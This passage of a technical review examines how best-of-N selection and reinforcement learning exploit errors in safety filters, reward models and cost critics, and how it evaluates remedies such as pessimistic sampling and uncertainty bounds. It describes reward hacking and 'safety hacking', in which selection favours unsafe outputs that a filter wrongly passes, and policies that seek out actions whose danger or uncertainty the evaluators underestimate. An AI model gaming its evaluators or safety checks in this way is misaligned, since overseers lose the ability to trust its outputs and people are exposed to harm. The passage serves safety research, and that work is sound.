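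Among cases in which at least one draft passed the filter, the hacking rate rose from 9.1% with one draft to 13.4% with 256. Wachi and colleagues then replaced the Beaver reward model with Skywork-Reward-V2 and kept the answers, the filter's decisions and the safety labels the same. The rate with 256 drafts fell to 6.8%.

They also split the rate into cases where no safe answer had passed the filter and cases where an unsafe answer outscored an available safe one:

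| | One draft | 256 drafts, Beaver | 256 drafts, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe answer available | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe answer outscored a safe one | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total, before rounding | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

Extra drafts nearly always provided a safe alternative, whichever reward model ranked the answers. The difference between 13.4% and 6.8% must therefore come from how the reward models ranked the same accepted answers. Unsafe answers were overrepresented among those Beaver scored highest and underrepresented among those Skywork scored highest.

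The reason may be how the two reward models were trained. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained Beaver on rankings of helpfulness alone. In their example, a full answer to a question about committing serious violence ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained their model on 26 million pairs of answers reflecting a broad range of preferences. The version used in this experiment scored 96.7 out of 100 on the safety part of one benchmark and 82.8 on a harmlessness test in another.

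Skywork may therefore have worked as a second safety check. If so, a drawback of keeping harm out of the reward is that the reward model gives no protection when the filter makes a mistake. But Wachi and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two reward models differ in many other ways.

### How much the measurements support

The rise with Beaver falls far short of the near-certainty in the toy simulation. This may be partly because 256 drafts is too few, or because the tail condition holds for only some prompts. Similarly, the fall with Skywork doesn't show what would happen with a million drafts. All the prompts were adversarial, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

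A different filter, ShieldGemma, gave a similar pattern. Wachi and colleagues set its threshold to accept about 82% of the calibration answers, close to Llama Guard's 83%. With Beaver as the reward model, hacking rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. The standard errors were 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, so the total increase is somewhat uncertain. The change in the causes of hacking is clearer. Cases with no safe alternative fell from 12.1% to 1.0%, while cases in which an unsafe answer outscored a safe one rose from zero to 13.8%.

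These rates exclude prompts for which the filter rejected every draft. With ShieldGemma, such prompts fell from 14.2% to 1.3% of the total as the number of drafts grew. If the hacking rates are simple shares of the answered prompts, unsafe answers rose from about 10% to 15% of all prompts, a larger increase than in the reported rates. A system that keeps drafting until something passes the filter loses some of the protection of not answering.

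The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, and selection could make them more frequent. Suppose it sometimes labels detailed but harmless answers as unsafe, and Beaver scores detailed answers more highly. Measured hacking would then rise with N even if actual harm did not. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, also scored the selected answers for safety and usefulness. With Beaver, both scores fell as N grew. That makes this explanation less likely, but human labels for a sample of the selected answers would be better evidence.

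### Robots, repeated choices and adaptive search

A simulator can show whether an action was really unsafe. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, used one to test a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. At each decision, the model proposed N short sequences of movements. A second simulator, with errors the researchers had added, predicted what each sequence would do, and the accurate simulator then checked the selected sequence.

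In one test, a filter removed every sequence with a predicted safety violation, and the system chose the remaining sequence that made the most progress on the task. The predicted position of each object was typically off by 10 centimetres in each direction. Over the same set of saved decisions, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidate sequences to 161 with 75. In every unsafe choice, the faulty simulation had missed the violation.

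Some of that rise may come from counting more decisions rather than from ranking candidates by reward. The filter is more likely to reject every candidate when there are only five, and Khattar and colleagues left such decisions out of the count. A decision that is counted only when there are 75 candidates can add an unsafe choice even if the ranking doesn't favor unsafe actions.

Adding more candidates still helped slightly on average when the system ranked them by a weighted sum of safety and progress. Across 60 tasks and three kinds of prediction error, the share of runs with a violation fell from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75. With accurate predictions it fell to 4.5%, so the errors removed most of the benefit. On one group of tasks involving people, violations rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75. However, Khattar and colleagues highlighted this group because the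 effect was strong there, and each rate comes from only 50 runs.

The theorems of Wachi and colleagues assume N independent drafts that the system filters once and ranks once. They also cover complete robot runs, provided that each run is sampled independently as a whole. They don't cover a robot that replans during a run, and its risks can accumulate. Khattar and colleagues' robot chose new movements every five steps, which allows 40 decisions in a 200-step run. If each decision had an independent 1% chance of missing a danger, the chance of missing at least one during the run would be about 33%.

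The theorems also don't cover adaptive search, such as tree search or repeated self-revision, which uses the scores of earlier attempts to guide later ones. Wachi and colleagues have not measured the effect, but they suggest that repeatedly steering towards high scores may amplify the filter's errors more strongly.

### Limiting how strongly selection can favour an output

One remedy is to limit how far selection can differ from a random choice among the accepted drafts. Wachi and colleagues measure this difference with a coverage coefficient, C. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of the square of the probability that the system selects the answer, divided by the probability that a random accepted draft is that answer. C equals 1 for random selection and grows as selection concentrates on answers that are rare among the accepted drafts.

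Let κ be the share of accepted drafts that are unsafe. The probability of safety hacking then satisfies:

|P(hacking) − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ)).

If κ is 0.01 and C is 2, the hacking rate can't exceed about 11%, however many drafts the system considers. In the example with two possible answers, choosing the highest-reward draft out of 100 gives a C of about 40, which is why the hacking rate can reach 63%.

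Their method for keeping C low, constrained pessimistic sampling, replaces the choice of the highest reward with a weighted random draw. It first limits the learned rewards to a fixed range, so that no single score can dominate. Each accepted draft then gets the weight:

max(0, (limited reward − cutoff) / β),

where the method sets the cutoff so that the weights average 1. Suppose three accepted drafts have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β at 1, the cutoff is 0, and the probabilities of selection are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. With β at 3, the cutoff is −2, and the probabilities are 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9. A larger β therefore brings the choice closer to random. C can't exceed 1 plus the width of the reward range divided by β.

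In the toy simulation, with rewards limited to between 0 and 4 and β at 1, the hacking rate stayed between 0.015 and 0.024 at every number of drafts. The bound allows a rate of about 0.34, so it is very loose here. With β at 0.02, which is close to simply taking the highest reward, the hacking rate was 0.15 at 8,192 drafts.

The method can't remove unsafe answers that pass the filter. Even when C is 1, the bound allows a hacking rate of κ, because a random choice among accepted answers can still pick an unsafe one. Improving the filter reduces κ directly. Wachi and colleagues prove that κ is at most the filter's mean squared error divided by the product of the squared threshold and the share of drafts that pass. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1, a threshold of 0.95 and 83% of drafts passing, κ is at most about 1.3%.

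In the language-model experiment, when Beaver ranked the answers, constrained pessimistic sampling kept hacking closer to the random baseline than taking the highest reward did. With Skywork and 256 drafts, however, its hacking rate was 8.7%, against 6.8% for taking the highest reward. Skywork tended to give its top scores to safe answers, and the weighted draw lost some of that advantage because it chose lower-ranked answers more often. The bound limits departures from κ in both directions, so it restricts improvements in safety as well as losses.

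The method is therefore most useful when designers don't know whether the answers the reward model scores highest are safe. If they have reliable safety labels for a sample of accepted answers, they can compare the highest scores of the safe and unsafe ones, and perhaps choose a better reward model. The comparison matters most for extreme scores, but it is difficult there because a small sample contains few of them.

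Khattar and colleagues also tested a weighted random draw, but without a filter and with a different weighting formula. When the faulty simulation exaggerated the arm's response to commands, the setting with the highest task success lowered violations from 9.5% to 7.2% of runs. No single setting was best for every kind of error.

### Pessimism about reward alone

Constrained pessimistic sampling adapts a method for handling errors in the reward model, which cause problems even without a safety filter. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of selection methods including best-of-N, true reward must eventually decline after an initial rise as selection becomes more aggressive. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) explain the pattern by bounding how far the selected answer falls short of a good alternative.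 One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N, because more drafts make a good answer more likely to appear. The other part grows in proportion to √N times the reward model's typical error. The bound for their weighted random draw doesn't grow with N.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead adjust the score of each answer. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network tends to predict these features badly on unusual answers, so Yu, Wu and Block treat its prediction error as a sign of uncertainty and subtract a multiple of it from the reward. The system then returns the answer with the highest adjusted score.

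On a set of school mathematics problems, with 512 drafts per problem, accuracy was 81.1% with the adjustment and 71.5% without it. On BigBench-Hard, a more varied set of reasoning problems, accuracy was 1.7% with the reward model alone and 11.0% with the adjusted score. The uncertainty penalty alone did best, at 22.1%, so including the reward model lowered accuracy there. Yu and colleagues also prove an advantage over ordinary best-of-N, but in a setting that *From Curiosity to Caution* describes as a simplified abstraction rather than a realistic model of language.

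Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety tasks but did not test it on any. It might help when an unsafe answer is unusual and its high reward is a mistake. It would do little against unsafe answers that are common among a model's drafts, since the network would learn to predict their features too. It also would not help when the reward is correct. A harmful answer that the filter wrongly passes can be the most detailed and useful one for the person asking, so its high helpfulness score is accurate.

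## Penalising uncertainty about safety

The penalties and filters described so far use the safety model's best guess and ignore how reliable it is. The main remedy is to replace the estimated cost with an upper confidence bound:

upper bound = estimated cost + k × uncertainty.

A larger k makes the agent more pessimistic about actions it knows little about. The delivery robot's shortcut has an estimated accident probability of 0.15, with a standard error of 0.15. With λ at 20, the shortcut scores 13 when k is zero, and each unit of k lowers that score by 20 × 0.15 = 3. At k = 1 the shortcut ties with the corridor at 10, and at any larger k the robot prefers the corridor. At k = 2, for example, the bound on the accident probability is 0.45, so the shortcut scores 16 − 9 = 7.

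Doubling λ to 40 would lower the shortcut's score as much as setting k to 1. But it would also make the robot give up a third route, which has a return of 13 and an accident probability that the designers know to be 0.1. The bound doesn't change that route's score of 11, because there is no uncertainty about its accident probability, so the route still scores higher than the corridor.

The bound also helps when there are many options. With ten shortcuts, each with a true accident probability of 0.4, the chance that at least one looks acceptable falls from 95% without the bound to 39% at k = 1 and about 4% at k = 2. These figures assume that the robot uses the correct standard error for every shortcut.

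### Where the uncertainty comes from

If the robot counts accidents, the usual formula for the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed accident rate and n is the number of trips. One accident in six trips gives about 0.15. If all six trips pass without an accident, the formula gives zero, and the bound is zero for any k.

A Bayesian estimate avoids this by starting from a prior belief and updating it. If every accident probability is equally likely beforehand, six safe trips give an estimate of 0.125 with a standard deviation of 0.11. The bound at k = 2 is then about 0.35, and the robot takes the corridor. The weakness of this method is that the bound depends on the prior. Designers who start out confident that shortcuts are safe would get a smaller bound from the same six trips.

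Some methods apply the same idea to a learned model of how the world responds to actions. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adds a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the cost at every step, so each unfamiliar state a plan passes through raises the plan's total cost. The paper proves that this total is an upper bound on the expected cost. Such a bound holds in the real world only if the real world is among those the model treats as plausible.

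With neural networks, a common choice is an ensemble, a group of cost critics trained on the same task from different random starting weights. The critics tend to differ more where data are scarce, so the spread of their estimates serves as the uncertainty, though it can't reveal a mistake that they all make. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest estimate in the ensemble instead of the mean plus a multiple of the spread, and describes this as a heuristic.

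A single network can also predict the spread of outcomes along with the average. This takes less computation, but the spread mostly reflects chance. For a route with an accident probability of 0.15, the outcome of one trip has a standard deviation of about 0.36, whether the estimate comes from six trips or ten thousand. Li and colleagues separate chance from safety uncertainty by training several critics that each predict the whole distribution of costs. They measure chance by the spread within one critic's prediction, and safety uncertainty by how much the critics disagree about the same part of the distribution.

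### A bound on the cost critic

Wu and colleagues developed their bound after finding that SAC-Lag severely underestimated cost. Their method also adapts λ during training, but it replaces the single cost estimate with the mean of an ensemble's estimates plus k times their standard deviation. With k = 2, this sum was an approximate upper bound on the true cost in the two tasks where SAC-Lag had underestimated it.

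The policy update penalises each action by λ times its bound, and the λ update compares the average bound with the budget.

The λ update must also use the bound, because otherwise the robot's multiplier would still fall to zero. With k at 2, the robot would keep to the corridor only until λ fell below 13.3. It would then switch to the shortcut, whose plain estimate is under the budget, and λ would keep falling. Once λ reached zero, the penalty, which is λ times the bound, would be zero for any k.

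If the λ update also uses the bound, λ rises whenever the robot takes the shortcut. It settles around 13.3, and the robot takes the shortcut on about 44% of trips (0.2/0.45). Its true accident rate is then about 0.18 per trip, within the budget.

*BCPPO* (2026) uses disagreement between critics to penalise the policy, and a separate controller to adjust λ according to the mean cost. For the robot, this would prevent the collapse only if the mean came from recorded accidents rather than the faulty safety model.

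### Keeping the policy steady

Even with the bound, the robot can swing between using the shortcut on every trip and never using it. Wu and colleagues therefore add a step they call local policy convexification, which penalises the square of the distance from the budget. Write U for the average upper bound and w for a fixed weight, which is 10 in most of their tasks. The policy then maximises:

R − λ × (U − d) − (w/2) × (U − d)².

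If U is far enough below the budget d, the method drops both penalties and maximises reward alone. Otherwise, the effective penalty weight on cost is λ + w × (U − d), which increases as soon as a violation occurs, before λ has adjusted.

Without the squared term, the robot is indifferent between all mixtures of the two routes when λ is about 13.3, and any change in λ makes it always take one of them. With the squared term and w at 10, small changes in λ cause only moderate changes in behaviour. The best share of shortcut trips is 52% when λ is 13, 44% when it is 13.3 and 30% when it is 14.

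A steadier policy also keeps collecting data about the same situations. The critics' estimates for those situations then move closer together, and the bound falls towards the true cost. Wu and colleagues observed this on Hopper and on the navigation task PointButton2. Early in training on PointButton2, however, the bound was not above the true cost. They think this happened because costs are rare in that task and so hard to learn.

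The complete method, CAL, uses four or six critics and sets k to 0.5 on every task but one, where k is 0.8. Across simulated navigation and running tasks, with six training runs each, CAL clearly outperformed three other off-policy methods when data were limited. It earned about as much reward as the on-policy methods did after 5 million steps, but used far fewer samples. None of the five on-policy methods stayed within the budget on every task, although one earned more than CAL on several navigation tasks.

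CAL usually made 20 training updates per step in the simulator, more than most of the other off-policy methods made by default. When Wu and colleagues gave those methods more updates on two tasks, the methods earned higher rewards but were no safer.

The best evidence for the bound itself comes from removing it by setting k to zero. Violations then rose significantly, and the method never settled within the budget on two navigation tasks, PointButton2 and CarButton1. A very large k reduced reward. Removing the squared penalty instead caused severe swings in both reward and cost.

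Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where a policy bid for advertising slots on behalf of 47,244 advertisers. The aim was to maximise the advertisers' total payments while meeting each one's target return on investment. The policy could change only once a week, so an error would affect about 51 million bids before anyone could correct it. In the fourth week the results were:

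| Method | Payments (rescaled) | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | 25.6 | 22.7% |
| CVPO | 51.1 | 20.5% |
| SAC-PIDLag | 58.2 | 23.1% |
| CUP | 95.8 | 19.5% |
| CAL | 226.4 | 17.3% |

CAL did best on both measures but still missed more than one target in six. The payment figures are rescaled for confidentiality, so their ratios may mean little. The test also compares whole methods, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the bound.

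### The bound as a switch

An agent that learns only from recorded data can't collect more to correct its critics. Guo and colleagues developed DRCORL for this setting. It uses the same ensemble bound to decide what to optimise. A diffusion model, which generates realistic samples from random noise, first learns to imitate the recorded behaviour. Training then penalises the policy for moving away from that behaviour.

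DRCORL improves reward alone if the average bound is safely below the budget, and reduces cost if the bound is well above it. In between, it combines the two directions of improvement. When these conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other and then averages them.

With a margin of 0.05 on either side of the robot's budget, the plain estimate of 0.15 would put the shortcut barely inside the region where only reward counts. With k at 1, the bound is 0.30, and training would reduce cost instead. A switch is therefore very sensitive to underestimates near the boundary, because it can remove cost from the objective altogether.

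Guo and colleagues compared DRCORL with six other methods on four simulated running tasks. They rescaled the costs so that anything below 1 was within the budget. DRCORL met the budget on all four tasks, while every other method exceeded it on at least one. Here are its results beside those of two of the others:

| | DRCORL: return / cost | CPQ: return / cost | BCQ-Lag: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
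| Ant | 0.88 / 0.89 | −1.01 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 8.40 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.86 / 0.00 | 0.71 / 14.7 | 1.06 / 63.9 |
| Hopper | 0.68 / 0.79 | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.81 / 14.9 |
| Walker2D | 0.74 / 0.30 | 0.08 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.07 |

CPQ assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions, which kept it within the budget on three tasks but left it with very little reward on two of them. BCQ-Lag, which uses a multiplier, beat DRCORL on both measures on Walker2D.

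These results are good, but they show little about the effect of the bound. The main ablations vary the budget and how strongly the policy is kept close to recorded behaviour, but they don't vary k. DRCORL also trains its cost critics to give higher estimates for the policy's own actions, which could account for much of the safety.

### Penalties on uncertain reward

A similar penalty is popular in work on reward hacking, where the doubtful quantity is the reward. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a reward model, PURM, that predicts both an average reward and a spread for each answer from a language model. Training then maximises:

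predicted reward − k × uncertainty.

Subtracting the predicted spread directly worked less well than using PURM's measure of uncertainty, which is the average overlap between an answer's predicted reward distribution and those of other answers. With k at 10, the model trained with PURM produced answers that beat GPT-4o's in up to 54.7% of comparisons, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary reward model and 50.3% for the best of three ensemble methods. Performance peaked after 960 training steps with PURM and after 640 with the ordinary reward model. With k at 50, the model did not learn a stable strategy.

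The overlap measure depends on the distance between the two distributions' averages as well as on their spreads. Two distributions with a spread of 1 overlap completely if their averages are equal, but the measure drops to 0.14 if the averages are 4 apart. An answer with a hugely inflated reward would therefore count as fairly certain, unless its predicted spread were also large.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides instead of subtracting. With the settings used in the experiments, an action's score is:

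estimated value / (1 + disagreement between critics + disagreement between annotators).

In a grid world with three "trap" squares that gave a misleading reward, this cut visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with a standard method. But one of the three simulated annotators gave much noisier ratings at the traps than elsewhere, so the uncertainty there was built into the simulation. The agent's average reward was 1.23, whereas walking straight to the goal would have given about 8, so it probably avoided the traps without often reaching the goal.

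Division also favours uncertain actions when values are negative. An action with a value of −10 and a total disagreement of 4 scores −2, which is better than the score of an action whose value is known to be −10. Singha's proof that the score behaves sensibly covers only positive values.

Neither penalty changes the delivery robot's choice. The shortcut's return is known to be 16, so its uncertainty is zero. Subtracting a multiple of that uncertainty leaves 16, and so does dividing by 1. After the ordinary safety penalty, the shortcut still scores 13 and the corridor 10. Singha acknowledges that the method assumes any safety constraints are correct and addresses only doubtful rewards.

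A penalty on reward uncertainty can still protect the robot if the method measures uncertainty in the whole penalised score, because that includes uncertainty about cost. The shortcut's score of 13 has a standard error of 20 × 0.15 = 3, and subtracting this once gives 10, the same as using a cost bound with k = 1.

### Agreement without evidence

The argument for a cost bound assumes that reported uncertainty is high wherever the cost estimate is badly wrong. An ensemble that lacks the right data may not meet this condition. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) studies pessimistic estimates of reward in offline learning. It argues that an ensemble can't make accurate predictions about poor actions if the records contain only good ones. The paper's method sometimes needed an additional penalty on actions outside the data. If the robot's records come from careful drivers,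 they might show no accidents on the shortcut, and every critic could then predict that it is safe.

In Sun and colleagues' comparison, an ensemble of five reward models had a related problem. Its uncertainty estimates were similar for ordinary chat and for unfamiliar material, including mathematics, legal questions, and text in Chinese and Japanese. PURM's uncertainty was clearly higher on the unfamiliar material. The comparison tested reward models, but an ensemble of cost models could have the same problem.

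The training procedure can also make critics agree too much, or even turn pessimism into optimism. For simplicity, many methods train all the critics towards one shared target that already includes the uncertainty penalty. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that this penalty can change sign as it spreads through the network, because raising the prediction for one state may lower it for another.

Suppose an estimate depends on two later states with weights of 1 and −2, and the critics' spread is 1 at both. A shared target subtracts 1 for the first state but adds 2 for the second, so uncertainty raises the estimate by 1. If each critic learns from its own predictions, the method combines the states before measuring the spread. A spread can't be negative, so subtracting it never raises the estimate.

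In 221 of 1,000 runs of a toy simulation, shared targets produced a bonus for at least one action. On difficult maze tasks, methods with shared targets failed completely, while the version with independent targets did better than earlier methods. Ensembles that save compute by sharing parts of one network also failed on these tasks with most settings. CAL's cost critics have separate targets, so CAL avoids the problem with shared targets.

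### Errors that every critic shares

Even fully separate critics can make the same mistake if they learn from the same flawed data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits each evaluator's error into a part shared by all the evaluators and a part specific to that evaluator. Averaging the evaluators' scores reduces the specific parts, but the shared part remains in the average and has no effect on how much the evaluators disagree.

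They prove that a shared error can't be detected from the evaluators' scores alone. Suppose three critics put the shortcut's accident probability at 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16. The true probability could be 0.15, with errors of at most 0.01. It could also be 0.40, with a shared error of −0.25 plus the same small errors. The critics' outputs are identical in both cases, so detecting the shared error requires outside evidence, such as real accident counts.

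How much an ensemble is worth depends on the average correlation between its members' errors, ρ. If J members have equally large errors, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ).

In one test, Afrin and Shihab found that four language-model evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent evaluators.

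The correlation also determines how misleading the critics' disagreement is. Suppose four cost critics each have a typical error of 0.15, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The critics will typically differ by about 0.04, but their average will be off by about 0.14. A designer who treats this spread as the standard error of the average will think the average is more than three times as accurate as it is.

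Other work on reward models also finds that shared errors limit ensembles. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, with suitable unbiased reward models, the loss from imperfect rewards shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, but notes that ensembling can't resolve shared mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal found experimentally that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in their final round of training.

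Using the most pessimistic estimate in an ensemble can work even if the members aren't fully independent. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) says that taking the lowest reward estimate works as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the reward. For the robot, using the highest accident estimate is protective if at least one critic's estimate is above 0.3. Adding critics helps only if it makes an estimate above 0.3 more likely.

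### How large k has to be

If the ensemble's uncertainty were 0.05 instead of 0.15, the bound at k = 2 would be only 0.25. The shortcut would score 16 − 5 = 11, and the robot would take it. With λ fixed at 20, k would have to exceed 3 for the robot to choose the corridor.

With an adaptive λ and a budget, k has to be larger still. The robot uses the shortcut on a fraction of trips equal to 0.2 divided by the bound, so its true accident rate stays within the budget only if the bound is at least 0.4. That requires a k of about 1.7 if the ensemble's uncertainty estimate is the correct 0.15, and 5 if it is 0.05. CAL's usual setting of 0.5 would be too low in either case. Even with the correct uncertainty, it would give a bound of 0.225, so the robot would take the shortcut on 89% of trips and have a true accident rate of 0.36.

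CAL's k is not necessarily too low in general, because CAL keeps collecting data and the robot in this example does not. Settings vary a great deal between methods. For example, Ghasemipour and colleagues used between 4 and 8 standard deviations on their maze tasks. Designers evidently can't treat ensemble spread as a standard error in a textbook formula, so they have to choose k by testing it against real outcomes.

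The right k also grows with the number of options, because the largest error grows too. Among a thousand independent, normally distributed errors, the largest can average more than three standard deviations. A bound that is cautious enough for one route may therefore be too weak for a policy that chooses among thousands of actions.

### Searching for false confidence

An agent that minimises the upper bound will favour actions whose uncertainty is underestimated, just as an agent that minimises the estimate favours actions whose danger is underestimated. If five of the ten shortcuts have a reported uncertainty of 0.05 instead of the correct 0.15, then at k = 2 each of those five has a 9% chance of looking acceptable, compared with 0.4% for each of the others. The chance that at least one of the ten looks acceptable rises to 39%, from 4% when all ten uncertainties are correct. About 96% of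 the shortcuts that look acceptable come from the five with underreported uncertainty.

There is some evidence that training finds errors shared by a whole ensemble. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems using scores from several evaluator models. Its accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising. The same happened with a single evaluator. The model seems to have found strategies that earned high scores from all the evaluators. The combined score included no penalty for disagreement, so the experiment shows that training can exploit shared errors, but not whether a penalty would increase or reduce this.

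Singha did use such a penalty. In the smallest grid world, the agent visited the trap about 4 times per episode when the penalty used only disagreement between critics, and about zero times when it also used disagreement between annotators. Singha attributes the visits under the critic-only penalty to "spurious agreement" among the critics. That is plausible, but the annotators' extra noise at the traps would have produced the same improvement whether or not the critics agreed too much.

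*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) provides evidence on the other side. The researchers deliberately made the reward models in an ensemble differ from one another. On a summarisation task, training against the ensemble's average still led to clear overoptimisation: the ensemble's score rose while quality, as measured by a separate reward model, fell. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement within the ensemble kept the uncertainty within a reasonable range and eliminated the overoptimisation. However, the separate model is also only a stand-in for human judgement and may share some of the ensemble's errors.

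Afrin and Shihab found no clear benefit from the penalty when they used five evaluators to choose among 32 candidate answers to mathematics problems. Choosing by the penalised score gave a correct answer for 10.8% of 120 problems and choosing by the plain average for 10.0%, a difference of one problem. The model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

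None of these experiments measures safety costs. The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who compared CAL's bound with the true cost of the current policy. On Hopper, the bound started above the true cost and approached it as training continued, the opposite of what one would expect if the policy were successfully exploiting false confidence. But CAL had the advantage of fresh data, which DRCORL lacks, and Guo and colleagues don't report how DRCORL's bound compares with the true cost.

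Researchers could test this more directly in a simulator by comparing the critics' estimated uncertainty with their actual error, both for the actions a trained policy chooses and for random actions in the same states. If the estimates understated the error by more for the chosen actions, and the gap grew during training, this would be good evidence that the policy was learning to favour actions whose uncertainty the critics underestimate.

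## The price of caution and ways to reduce uncertainty

An upper confidence bound can keep the delivery robot off an acceptable route. With k = 2, the robot takes the corridor instead of the shortcut. This gains 2 units of penalised return per trip if the shortcut's true accident probability is 0.4, but loses 3 units per trip if it is 0.15, as the safety model estimates. If those were the only two possibilities, refusing the shortcut would increase the average penalised return only if 0.4 were more than 60% likely to be the true value.

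The loss also tends to last, because a robot that refuses a route collects no data about it. The standard error stays at 0.15, so the robot refuses the route again the next day. This is the main objection to pessimism, and researchers have responded by making caution more selective and by looking for ways to learn about uncertain actions without many accidents.

### Critics that see danger everywhere

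*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic to deliberately overestimate the probability of failure. An extra term in the critic's training raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. Before acting, the agent samples up to 100 actions from its policy until it finds one with an estimate below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the action with the lowest estimate.

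The method Bharadhwaj and colleagues developed cut failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, across five kinds of simulated robot task. They also prove an upper limit on the probability of failure after each policy update. The limit falls as the critic's overestimate grows, so minimising the limit alone would mean making the overestimate ever larger.

Bethell and colleagues argue that such critics overestimate cost over large areas and so blur the line between dangerous actions and merely unfamiliar ones. This can make an agent less careful, because a policy learns from the slope of the estimated cost, meaning how much the cost changes when the action changes slightly. Suppose the delivery robot is passing a pillar, and moving 10 centimetres further away would lower the accident probability from 0.30 to 0.20 but reduce the return by 1 unit. With λ at 20, the move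 reduces the penalty by 2 units, so it is worth making. If the critic overestimates the two probabilities as 0.95 and 0.93, the move appears to reduce the penalty by only 0.4 units, and the robot stays close to the pillar.

Adding the same amount to every estimate would leave the slopes unchanged, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so large overestimates bunch together near 1. Even a constant increase can push every action over a filter's threshold.

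### Caution where the critic is uncertain

The Uncertain Safety Critic, or USC, is the remedy that Bethell and colleagues propose. It applies the extra caution mainly to experiences about which the critic is uncertain. The uncertainty score for an experience is:

u = gᵀ (Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + δI)⁻¹ g.

Here g measures how the critic's prediction for that experience would respond to small changes in each of the network's parameters. The sum runs over all experiences in the current training batch, and δI is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. If n experiences in the batch are alike and unrelated to the rest, each has a score of roughly 1/n. An experience unlike all the others has a score close to 1.

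The extra caution has a weight of log(1 + u), which doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average. A unique experience with a high predicted cost therefore gets a weight of about 1.39, while one of fifty similar experiences with low predicted costs gets about 0.02. According to the paper, the weighted term raises the estimated costs of alternative actions. However, minimising the published loss function would lower those estimates, so it appears to have a sign reversed, and anyone reproducing the method should check the code.

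A refinement step is then meant to reduce the uncertainty. USC picks the most uncertain experiences in the batch and finds similar ones that the critic predicts with low uncertainty. It averages the costs of these neighbours, giving closer ones more weight, and moves the critic's predictions towards that average by a limited amount. With one neighbour at distance 1 and a cost of 0, and another at distance 3 and a cost of 0.4, the weighted average is 0.1.

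This refinement assumes that similar situations are about equally dangerous. If a narrow hazard lies between two safe places, the refinement can assign the hazard a low cost, and the critic's uncertainty falls without any new evidence. The refinement still helped in the experiments, lowering the average cost from 8.02 to 6.32 on the harder of two button-pressing tasks.

The tests covered six simulated tasks, with five training runs for each method. A car had to reach a goal or press the right button among hazards, a robot arm had to reach a target without moving too fast or too jerkily, and HalfCheetah had to keep to a speed limit. All the methods build on DDPG, a standard algorithm that pursues reward alone. The figures are averages during training:

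| Task (budget) | DDPG: reward / cost | Ordinary critic: reward / cost | Conservative critic: reward / cost | USC: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.02 |
| CarButton2 (5) | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
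| FetchReach (5) | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

USC's headline result is about 40% fewer safety violations than DDPG, which has no safety mechanism, on the CarButton1 task (Bethell et al., 2026 conference abstract). On that task, the ordinary and conservative critics both had slightly lower costs than USC, but USC earned a higher reward. USC's average cost was over budget on four of the six tasks.

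The other headline figure, about 83% less error in cost gradients than the ordinary critic, comes from CarGoal2. The error there was 0.58 for the ordinary critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for USC. This is good evidence that general overestimation distorts the gradients and that USC largely avoids the problem. The conservative critic was still the best at separating hazardous areas from safe ones.

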